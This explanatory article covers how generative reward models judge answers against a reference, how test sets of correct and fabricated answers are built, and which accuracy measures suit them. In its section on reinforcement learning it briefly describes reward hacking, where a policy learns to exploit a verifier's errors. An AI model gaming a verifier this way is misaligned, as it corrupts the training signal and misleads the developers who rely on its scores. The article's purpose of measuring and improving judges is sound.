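# How well generative reward models tell correct answers from fabricated ones

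## What a generative judge is asked to do

A reward model reads a question and a response and judges how good the response is. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding its responses so that it learns to write ones that receive higher rewards. This takes far more judgements than people could make, so a second model makes them. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text. It acts as a generative judge when it grades answers to questions that have a right answer. It reads the question, a candidate answer and usually a reference answer from the dataset's answer key, then writes a verdict on whether the candidate is correct.

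Older reward models output a score. Developers build them by adding a small output layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state into a single number, and training the result on pairs of responses that people have ranked. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. If two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that people prefer the first is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the human rankings. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a response that scores 3 should beat one that scores 1 about 88% of the time, and so should a response that scores 103 against one that scores 101. The scores don't measure whether either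 response is true.

A discriminative verifier judges only correctness, and it gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. The definition varies slightly between papers. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a classifier that is trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect and outputs the estimated probability that a solution is correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to xVerify, a fine-tuned answer checker, because xVerify outputs only a judgement, while the other trained checkers in the paper's comparison write out their reasoning.

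A generative judge writes its verdict as a word instead of giving it through a separate output. It produces that word like any other, by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). You can ask "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score, or let the model write and take the verdict from the text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls generative reward models of the first kind probability-based and those of the second critique-based. Reading only the text loses some information, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 can both end in a written "Yes". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) includes both readings as rewards in training, with a binary reward from the judge's output and a "soft" reward equal to the probability of its first output token.

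### The judging function

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the task as a function:

J(q, a∗, r) → {YES, NO}

Here q is the question, a∗ the reference answer and r the candidate response. The judge has to decide whether r agrees with a∗ as an answer to q. In training, YES gives a reward of 1 and NO gives 0. The function doesn't take into account style, length or the judge's own view of the right answer. If the reference answer is wrong, a judge that follows its instructions will be wrong too.

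One example uses a grade-school problem that asks how much money Ali has now if he had $21 and Leila gave him half of her $100. The reference answer is 71, and the candidate answer is "21+100-(100-100/2)". The bracket comes to 50, and 121 minus 50 is 71. A judge should accept the candidate answer because its value is right, even though the sum isn't worked out.

A program that compares the two strings will reject the candidate because they have almost no characters in common. A looser rule, which looks for the reference anywhere inside the candidate, also fails because the digits "71" never appear there. Such programs are rule-based checkers, which compare a candidate with the reference by fixed rules, without a language model. Better ones parse and evaluate mathematical expressions, so they could work out Ali's sum. They could also recognize that "1/2" equals "0.5", an example from *Checking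 the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) that a string matcher may get wrong.

Two cases from Huang and colleagues are harder to fix with more algebra. In a geometry problem, 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, one in radians and the other in degrees. Outside geometry, 0.5π is just a number, about 1.57, and a rule should not equate it with 90. The checker would therefore have to take the subject of the question into account. Matching "3 hours" with "180 minutes" likewise requires knowledge of units. A programmer can add a conversion for each such pair once someone has noticed it, but Huang and colleagues point out that writing a comprehensive set of rules takes time and expertise in the subject, and that even careful sets miss edge cases. A language model's training text already contains a great many such equivalences.

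Judges mostly work alongside rule-based checkers rather than replacing them. Rules take little compute, and an answer that passes them is nearly always correct, but they also reject some correct answers. Huang and colleagues therefore apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to the language model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) likewise credits rule-based rewards with high precision, and reports using a judge with a reference answer to avoid rejecting correct responses over their format.

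### With or without the key, one answer or two

The function J takes a reference answer, a∗, so this kind of judging is reference-based. The judge can grade an answer to a problem it could not solve, provided it can recognise that two expressions are equivalent. Without a∗, judging is reference-free, which is a different and usually harder task because the judge has to find the mistake itself.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the task with a problem about a man named Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The candidate solution prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42. It overlooks the word "each". The bundle costs $16, so Tim saves $34. Neither model was given this answer, which would have made the task much easier. A discriminative verifier gave the solution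 a score of 0.999. The generative judge worked through the steps in writing, marked the line about the bundle as incorrect, and gave a score of 0.0015.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) is about translating ordinary language into formal logic. The logic solver Z3 supplies the verdicts for training, but the finished judge has to work without Z3 or any reference. It takes its verdict from the model's distribution over the next token.

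The other distinction is how many answers the judge sees at once. In single grading, which many papers call pointwise, the judge gives one answer a yes or no, or a score on a scale such as 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers and picks the better one. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes how to turn these choices into a ranking of many answers, by voting or by a tournament. The winner of a pairwise comparison may still be incorrect, because the judge must pick one even when both answers are wrong.

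Both responses in a pair may also be correct. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark"; the other is a sentence that lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Their trained judge picks the first because the user asked for two, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to factual error. Pairwise grading suits open-ended requests for this reason. When a question has a single right answer and a key exists, single grading against the reference directly checks whether the response is correct.

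The *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) report describes a pairwise generative reward model that compares each response with "a fixed reference" on tasks that have no checkable answer. This reference is only something for the response to beat and may be false, whereas an entry in an answer key is supposed to be true.

### Where generative judges came from

Researchers were training models to check other models' final answers before generative judges existed. Pan and colleagues trace the practice to Cobbe and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021 alongside GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math problems. Verifiers in this line of work returned scores. Separately, researchers began prompting general-purpose language models to grade responses, without specially training them for it. Zheng and colleagues named this "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023 and found that strong models agreed with human preferences more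 than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, combined the two approaches in August 2024 by keeping the training and dropping the scoring layer. Their simplest verifier is trained on problems with solutions, each followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right word. Its score for a new solution is the probability it gives to "Yes". The fuller version writes out a check of the solution before answering. Because any one check may contain an error, they sample 32 checks of the same solution and average the probability of "Yes". A verifier with a scoring layer can't benefit from repeated checks in this way, because it gives the same solution the same score each time.

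The researchers needed examples to teach the model to write useful checks, but a language model working without a reference solution wrote poor ones. Keeping only the checks with correct verdicts still let bad reasoning through, because a guess between two verdicts is right half the time. They therefore showed the model a reference solution while it wrote the training examples, but withheld it from the finished verifier. They tested the verifier with Best-of-N, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the verifier picks one. The share of problems solved on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. With training on grade-school problems alone, the share solved on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, rose from 28% to 44.6%.

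Mahan and colleagues followed in October 2024 with the pairwise version. Their judge reads a request and two responses, then outputs a token indicating which response is better, either immediately or after written reasoning. Before any training as a judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered immediately picked the response labelled as preferred in 52.25% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, where chance is 50%. When it reasoned first and voted over 32 samples, it reached 67.75%. Training raised the reasoning judge to 73.9%, level with a conventional score-type model, and Mahan and colleagues report that it did considerably better than the score-type model on material unlike its training data.

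Fine-tuning the judge on its own reasoning, keeping just the examples that led to a correct verdict, left it at 67.4%, no better than before. The judge improved only when training also used the failures, by teaching it to prefer reasoning that led to the right choice over reasoning that led to the wrong one. So fluent reasoning before a verdict is not evidence that the reasoning improves the verdict.

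The two founding papers studied slightly different tasks from the one J describes. The verifiers of Zhang and colleagues grade single solutions without a reference, and the judges of Mahan and colleagues choose the preferable of two responses. Later work built on both designs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares pairwise judges that output only the letter A or B with judges that reason first, and trains the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used reinforcement learning to turn a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters into a judge that ranks two responses and scores the helpfulness of each. Reference-based grading of single answers spread because datasets with answer keys were plentiful and string matchers were rejecting correct answers.

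### Where judges work now

The most visible use of a generative judge is scoring benchmarks. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose a checker to suit each question set. They use exact string matching for one family of questions, a symbolic checker for mathematics, and test cases for programs. They use a judge for the science questions of GPQA and for SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which ask for facts in free wording. The judge's prompt is a few lines long. It supplies the question, the true answer and the predicted answer, and asks for only "YES" or "NO". The judge is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, small by current standards, and the team regraded the same answers with two judges from other model families in case the first had a systematic fault.

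Judges also filter training data. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) collected 540,000 mathematics problems from an internet forum and had two strong models write up to 32 solutions to each. A judge then compared every final answer with the expected one, and the team discarded the solutions that didn't match, which reduced the set from 5.2 million to 3.2 million. For about 350,000 of the problems, the team had no answer from the forum or had converted a proof exercise into a question with an answer. For these, it used the most common answer among the models' own solutions, so the judge was measuring agreement with other model solutions rather than with an answer from a person.

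The highest-stakes use is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi trace the name to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The policy, the model being trained, writes a group of responses to one question. A verifier checks each response against a trusted answer or test and returns 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If two of eight responses pass, the average is 0.25, so the two that passed end up with 0.75 and the other six with −0.25. The policy becomes more likely to produce responses like the two that passed and less likely to produce responses like the six that failed. If all eight receive the same verdict, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

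The verifier in this loop can be a rule-based answer checker, a program that runs code against tests, or a generative judge. Developers use judges when answers vary too much for rules to check. *Step 3.5 Flash* kept rules for logic, instruction following and code, but used language-model verifiers for science and mathematics questions, where they gained an average of 2.0% over a standard symbolic checker across 450 training steps. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language-model verifier both to supply the training reward and to score the benchmark afterwards. If one judge does both jobs, its mistakes can raise the training reward and the test score together. Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, so a policy can learn to exploit the verifier's errors, which is known as reward hacking.

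A judge makes a false negative error when it rejects a correct answer and a false positive error when it accepts a wrong one. How much each error matters depends on the use. On a benchmark, a false positive inflates the score of the model being tested. In a data filter, a false positive puts a wrong solution into the training set, while a false negative discards one correct solution, which hardly matters when 31 other solutions exist for the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a false negative penalises the policy for a correct answer, and a false positive rewards it for a wrong one.

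All four outcomes depend on what "correct" means, and it usually refers only to the final answer. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive. Luo and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the judge's prompt so that it cannot bias the verdict. The judge therefore accepts a lucky guess of 71 as readily as a sound calculation.

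## How a test set is made from true and fabricated answers

To measure how often a judge makes each kind of error, you need answers whose correctness you already know. You can collect answers from models and have people grade them. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) did this in *Judging the Judges* with nine models and 400 quiz questions from TriviaQA, for a total of 3,600 answers. Starting from an answer key takes less work because nobody has to grade anything. The reference answer is the correct candidate, and an answer written to contradict it is a wrong one.

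The label then comes from how the answer was made. If you change 71 to 72 in the answer about Ali's money, you know the result is wrong. This takes few resources. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) obtained 307,420 verdicts on constructed answers with ordinary processors and no human graders. The builder also chooses the mistake, and can therefore trace a poor score to one type of error. Answers collected from models contain a mix of mistakes the builder didn't choose, often several in one answer.

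### One question and eleven candidates

Thakur and colleagues illustrate their grading categories with the question "Excluding Lady Jane Grey, who were the five monarchs of the House of Tudor?" The reference answer is "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I", in any order. The table lists candidate answers that a test-set builder could make from this reference. The wrong name, the extra name, the missing numerals and the refusal come from Thakur and colleagues, and the others follow methods from other test sets.

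| Candidate | Recipe | Label | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I | Copy the reference | Correct | Matching identical text |
| Elizabeth I, Mary I, Edward VI, Henry VIII and Henry VII | Reorder it | Correct | Ignoring order where it doesn't matter |
| Henry VII, his son Henry VIII, and Henry VIII's children Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I | Paraphrase it | Correct | Finding the answer among extra true details |
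| Henry VII, James I, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I | Change a name | Wrong | Checking every item |
| Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VII, Mary I and Elizabeth I | Change a number | Wrong | Noticing one added character |
| Henry VII, Henry VIII, Lady Jane Grey, Mary I and Elizabeth I | Ask a model for a plausible falsehood | Wrong | Reading the question, which excludes her |
| James I, Charles I, Charles II, James II and Anne | Borrow the answer to a question about the Stuarts | Wrong | Rejecting true facts that answer something else |
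| Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I, James I, and Elizabeth I | Add a name | Wrong | Noticing an error beside a complete answer |
| Henry VIII, Mary I and Elizabeth I | Leave part out | Wrong, or partly right | Checking completeness |
| Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth | Drop the numerals | Disputed | How exact an answer must be |
| I'm sorry but I do not know | Refuse | Wrong, or a label of its own | Telling a refusal from an answer |

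The last three labels depend on a rule that the builder has to choose, though few people would dispute the first eight. For example, a reader who knows the period will understand the answer with the missing numerals, because no other Tudor monarch was named Edward, Mary or Elizabeth. Thakur and colleagues count it as under-specified and therefore wrong, but their best judges mostly accepted such answers. On real answers from a small Llama model, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of those that named a wrong entity but only 33.9% of the under-specified ones, and Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%. A good judge can therefore look careless on a test set with many under-specified answers and nearly perfect on one without them.

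If a question asks for five monarchs and an answer names three, a judge limited to YES or NO must mark it wrong, but one that awards partial credit can give it some. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, has a third label, besides correct and incorrect, for refusals. Its grading prompt also marks an answer of the form "X or Y" incorrect unless every option is right, so "Edward VI or Edward VII" would fail. With these explicit rules, a human annotator and the judge agreed on 98.0% of the answers to questions with a single answer.

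### Making the correct candidates

Thakur and colleagues gave judges answers that matched one of the dataset's references word for word, and many of the judges rejected some of them. Ambiguity or unfamiliar wording can't explain these rejections, since the two texts are the same. Rule-based checkers make similar mistakes. Xin cites an earlier finding that one standard evaluation program accepts only about 94% of its reference answers when it compares each one with itself.

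A language model usually writes the paraphrases, and it may change the meaning by accident. To catch such errors, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a check in *TinyV*. They used a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to vary answers to mathematics problems by changing the typesetting, approximating a number or using another expression of equal value, then used other model calls to confirm that the variants were still correct. They made the variants to train a small checker, but the same method would work equally well for testing one. Approximation is the riskiest of the three changes, because whether 0.333 is an acceptable substitute for 1/3 depends on the question.

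Xin avoids the check by using rewrites that preserve the value by mathematical rule. For example, adding a full stop or a line break after 1/2 doesn't change its value, so if a checker rejects the result, nobody has to confirm that it made an error. Xin applied 43 transformations, including some that deliberately change the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers and ran four configurations of common checkers on the results. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms of answer it is supposed to handle.

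The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. The two lowest figures, 53.8% and 79.9%, came from two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, which disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In the default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, so a correct answer could fail because of a full stop. Another checker accepted 87.3% and crashed without a verdict on the remaining 12.7%, so it never rejected a correct answer. Xin records crashes separately because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have rejected them all. A generative judge can similarly fail to give a verdict by writing neither YES nor NO.

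The figures also depend on the choice of reference answers. Xin invented 2,000 of the 4,990 because sets and intervals were too rare in the real datasets. Without the invented ones, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. All four checkers are rule-based, so their rates are weak evidence of how a language model would do on the same rewrites.

A certified rewrite can still be a wrong answer to a question. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3, but it is wrong if the question asks for lowest terms.

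### Making the wrong candidates

The easiest way to fabricate an answer is to change a number in a correct one. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) did this to estimate reward models' error rates and correct for them during training. They set aside 20% of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and altered numbers in half of the correct answers, which left 747 right answers and 747 wrong ones. A reward model's false negative rate was the share of right answers it rejected, and its false positive rate was the share of wrong answers it accepted.

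One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. A Llama-based model accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%. For programming problems, El Mansouri and colleagues planted bugs in correct code, and a third model accepted 53% of the buggy samples and rejected 23.3% of the correct ones. All three are score-type reward models, not generative judges. The researchers applied a threshold to turn the scores into verdicts, so AceMath's strictness partly reflects the choice of threshold. A lower threshold would accept more correct answers, and probably more wrong ones.

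The size of the set limits the precision of these rates. Two per cent of 747 is about 15 answers. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that, with 95% confidence, the sum of a model's two error rates is within about 0.108 of the estimate. AceMath's sum is 0.412, so the true value could lie between about 0.30 and 0.52. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take four times as many answers, or nearly 3,000 of each kind.

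The size of the change also matters. In one of Xin's tests, every wrong answer differed from the reference by exactly one. Three of the four checkers rejected all of these answers. The fourth rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, a sensible tolerance for rounded decimals. Its overall false positive rate, 16.0% across 1,287 cases, does not show this pattern. Xin could find it only because the test fixed the size of the error and varied the size of the reference.

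Near misses can be made outside mathematics too. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a language-model verifier that judges from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. To test it, they altered runs that people had confirmed as successful. Near misses broke the goal slightly, for instance by saving a file under an almost-correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Harmless variants changed something irrelevant, such as window size or the number of open tabs. The verifier accepted 12% of the near misses and 94% of the harmless variants. The harmless variants are needed because a verifier that rejected every altered screen would accept no near misses but would be useless.

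For factual questions, a language model can write the false answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this early and on a large scale in *HaluEval*. They gave ChatGPT a question, its right answer and a passage of background knowledge, and asked for a plausible but false answer. The prompt described four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. It also limited the false answer to about five words more than the true one, which makes it harder to spot by length. In their example, the question is which US highway leads to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is Highway 60 and the fabricated one is Highway 70.

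ChatGPT wrote two false answers for each item, one from a single long prompt and one from a conversation that gave the instructions in stages, then chose the more convincing one. This produced 10,000 fabricated items each for question answering, dialogue and summarization. When Li and colleagues showed ChatGPT either the true or the false answer to a question, chosen at random, it classified the answer correctly 62.59% of the time. GPT-3 was correct 49.21% of the time, about the same as guessing. Both models are long out of date and judged without seeing the reference answer, so their scores don't indicate how well a current reference-based judge would do.

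This method of making test sets has stayed useful longer than the scores. For *RewardBench 2*, a test for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) told models to make subtle factual errors and mixed the results with ordinary responses to the same kind of request. Another part of the test uses a refined form of borrowing, in which a language model slightly changes a user's request and the response to the changed request serves as a wrong response to the original. That response can be fluent and on a related subject without doing what the user asked.

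A cruder way to borrow answers is to shuffle the answer key. This takes almost no effort, but the builder has to check that each new answer is wrong, because many mathematics problems have the answer 2 and a shuffled key will sometimes pair a question with a correct answer.

Thakur and colleagues tested judges on "Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question, which are wrong answers to every question in the set. The judges handled the repeated question well, but some accepted a significant number of the one-word answers, including Llama-2 70B, even though it agreed fairly well with people on ordinary answers. Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an unrelated word may evaluate the reference answer instead, but they say this needs more research.

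### Partly right answers and refusals

A test set for a judge that awards partial credit must include partly right answers. In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the long-term memory of AI assistants. During training, a second model answers questions from the stored memory, and a judge scores its answers against a reference and a list of points that earn credit. The team checked each question with five synthetic answers. The reference and a paraphrase should earn full credit, a partly right answer should earn some, and a distractor and a refusal should earn none. The distractors include outdated facts, such as a value that the user later replaced.

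In a pilot, faithful paraphrases averaged 0.90 out of 1, so the judge took off some credit for wording alone. The check covers the whole item, so if the five scores come out in the wrong order, the fault may lie with the judge, the list of points or one of the synthetic answers, and a person has to find out which. Fei and colleagues leave a human audit of the data to future work.

Their data also includes questions about things that the memory should not contain, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The correct answer to these is that no such record exists, which is close to what a refusal would say, so a builder can't label every refusal wrong.

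### From candidates to a finished set

Builders usually make more candidates than they need and then filter them, often for difficulty. Among the Tudor candidates, a difficulty filter would drop the list of Stuarts and keep the list with Edward VII. *HaluEval* uses this kind of filter to choose between two fabrications, but it can let through answers with wrong labels. The prompt asks ChatGPT to select the correct answer of the two. If one of the supposed fabrications is true, ChatGPT should pick it, and it will enter the set labeled "false". The more plausible builders want the fabrications to be, the more they need to check the labels separately.

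Many builders use additional language models for that check. In *RewardBench 2*, two models independently judge each response in the factuality set, and the response gets a label only if they agree. Xu and colleagues applied a similar rule to 226,000 real responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. They counted a response as correct if both of their models accepted it, and 87,000 (38.5%) passed. They then reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations in which one is clearly worse, then checks them with three layers of automated verification and a human audit.

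Requiring models to agree on an answer can remove difficult answers as well as ambiguous ones. The remaining answers are ones that models already find easy to agree on, so the next judge tested on them may look better than it is. Adding more models helps only to a limited extent because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

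The label check for the Tudor question should confirm the family relationships in the paraphrase, since an error there would make a correct candidate doubtful. It should also confirm that the plausible falsehood is false, which depends on the word "excluding" in the question. Someone must also either write a rule for the missing numerals or discard the candidate that lacks them.

If the builder drops the candidate without numerals and counts the partial answer and the refusal as wrong, the question has three correct candidates and seven wrong ones. A judge that rejected everything would be right 70% of the time. The builder could balance the set by writing four more correct paraphrases or dropping four of the wrong answers. Equal numbers are common. El Mansouri and colleagues used 747 of each, and Xu and colleagues drew a balanced 159,000 examples from a pool of 638,000. Malik and colleagues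 instead pair one correct response with three wrong ones in most of their test, because the judge has to find the best of four and a random choice succeeds only 25% of the time. These ratios are chosen for testing, and a policy in training will produce right and wrong answers in a different ratio.

### When the label is wrong

If a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found many wrong labels in a dataset that earlier researchers had used as a source of purely wrong answers. The dataset contained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to mathematics problems, labelled as incorrect. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key gave only one. In other cases the answer was equivalent to the key, but the checking program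 had failed to recognise this.

Zhu and Kang cleaned the dataset in stages. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. GPT-5, acting as a judge, then looked for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 random results, added any error patterns to the judge's prompt, and repeated the process with a fresh sample. The last 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems.

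GPT-5 Pro may have listed some invalid answers. Zhu and Kang point out that this does little harm here, because a false match only removes an item they could have kept. Invalid answers would matter if someone used the same lists to label answers as correct.

If a verification set had taken its wrong answers from the original dataset, 16.4% of them would actually have been correct. A perfect judge would have accepted those answers and been given a false positive rate of 16.4%. A judge that accepted only the answer in the key would have scored better, despite being worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

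Deliberate alteration is safer, but it can still produce a correct answer that gets labeled "wrong". If the question is "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" and the key has 11, changing the answer to 13 does this. Malik and colleagues test reward models on 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model passes if it scores all the listed correct answers above all the incorrect ones, and it also earns credit for not strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

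An answer key can also be wrong, and error rates vary widely. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports faults in about 30 of the first 100 questions of GSM8K. Grading problems accounted for 93.3% of these faults, wrong keys for 3.3% (about one question), and ambiguous questions for another 3.3%. Gupta and Joshi report wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of step-by-step grades for mathematical solutions. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples (62%) from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, with one author proposing each correction and another verifying it.

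An error in the answer key affects the two kinds of judging differently. If a reference-free judge correctly rejects the copied reference, the test counts this as a false negative. A reference-based judge is given the same wrong key that supplied the labels, so it can accept the copy, reject the fabrications and get a perfect score on the question, and the result will not reveal the error.

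## What an accuracy figure measures

A judge's verdicts on a verification set fall into four groups: correct answers it accepts (true positives, TP), wrong answers it rejects (true negatives, TN), wrong answers it accepts (false positives, FP) and correct answers it rejects (false negatives, FN). The usual scores all combine these counts.

Suppose a set has 500 true answers from an answer key and 500 fabricated ones. The judge accepts 480 of the true answers and 20 of the fabricated ones.

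| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 480/500 = 96% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 20/500 = 4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20/500 = 4% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 960/1,000 = 96% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 480/500 = 96% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 96% |
| Youden's J | TPR − FPR | 0.92 |

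Many papers use the medical testing terms "sensitivity" for the true positive rate and "specificity" for one minus the false positive rate. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

Four of these figures are 96% only because the set is balanced and the judge errs equally often on correct and wrong answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones, so it gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, while the raters gave it 72.0%. You couldn't tell from the 88.3% alone whether the judge had scored GPT-4o too low or too high.

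### The share of correct answers

A judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 50% on a balanced set and 90% on a set where nine answers in ten are correct. Its true positive rate and false positive rate are 100% on both sets, so its balanced accuracy stays at 50% and its J at 0. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank judges in the same order. A negative J means that the judge accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

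VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard are public sets for testing reference-based judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that half the answers in VerifyBench are correct, compared with only 29.1% in VerifyBench-Hard. A judge that rejected every answer would therefore score 70.9% on the hard set. Zhao and colleagues report that a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3% on that set, only 7.4 points above that baseline. The rule-based checker Math-Verify scored 76.0% on the hard set and only 67.0% on the easier one, probably because it rejects many answers and a larger share of the answers in the hard set are wrong.

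*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the weaker of two judges has the higher accuracy. The judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most of the responses were harmless, but Judge A had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

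Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each aimed at finding the judge that would best rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. They drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated judges were far worse than any in use, and the gap between the two methods may be different for real judges.

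J gives equal weight to a percentage point of false positives and a percentage point of false negatives. This suits comparisons between models, but in a data filter, rejecting many correct solutions may be acceptable. Gupta and Joshi note that practitioners get conflicting advice, some of it to put precision first and some to maximise J. Reporting both error rates lets readers apply their own weights.

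Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It can fall sharply when a smaller share of the graded answers is correct, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose the judge from the 500-and-500 test grades 1,000 answers, of which 100 are correct. It accepts 96 of the correct answers and 36 (4%) of the 900 wrong ones. Precision is therefore 96 out of 132, or 73%, while accuracy is still 96%. The measured pass rate is 13.2%, although only 10% of the answers are correct.

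| Correct answers in 1,000 | Measured pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| 500 | 50.0% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 13.2% | 72.7% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 19.5% |

The judge's errors raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. The two effects cancel out when the share of correct answers equals FPR / (FPR + FNR), which is 50% for this judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers (FPR) and rejects 10% of correct ones (FNR). That judge overrates every model whose true score is below 75%.

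A judge's errors also shrink the measured differences between models. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by J. If two models get 10% and 20% of answers right, the judge with a J of 0.92 scores them at 13.2% and 22.4%, which is a gap of 9.2 points. With Lee and colleagues' judge, which has a J of 0.6, the gap would be 6 points.

### Judges that give a score

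When a judge returns a score, such as the probability of "Yes", both of its error rates depend on the threshold above which an answer passes. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

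For example, suppose three correct answers score 0.99, 0.80 and 0.55, and three wrong ones score 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The correct answer scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepts all three correct answers and one wrong one. With a threshold of 0.7, it accepts two correct answers and no wrong ones. J is 0.67 at both thresholds, but the higher one is safer if false positives do more harm than false negatives.

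J is the height of the curve above the diagonal that represents guessing. A judge that writes only YES or NO gives a single point. Joining that point to the two ends of the diagonal with straight lines gives an area underneath equal to the judge's balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on labelled answers that are not used in the test, since a threshold tuned to the test answers will look better than it is.

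Gupta and Joshi cite a training method that scores a response by the probability the policy gives to the reference answer. On general questions, this score had an AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. AUC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite a theoretical result that the accuracy achievable with an imperfect verifier depends on the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is close to zero, and two judges with the same AUC can differ there.

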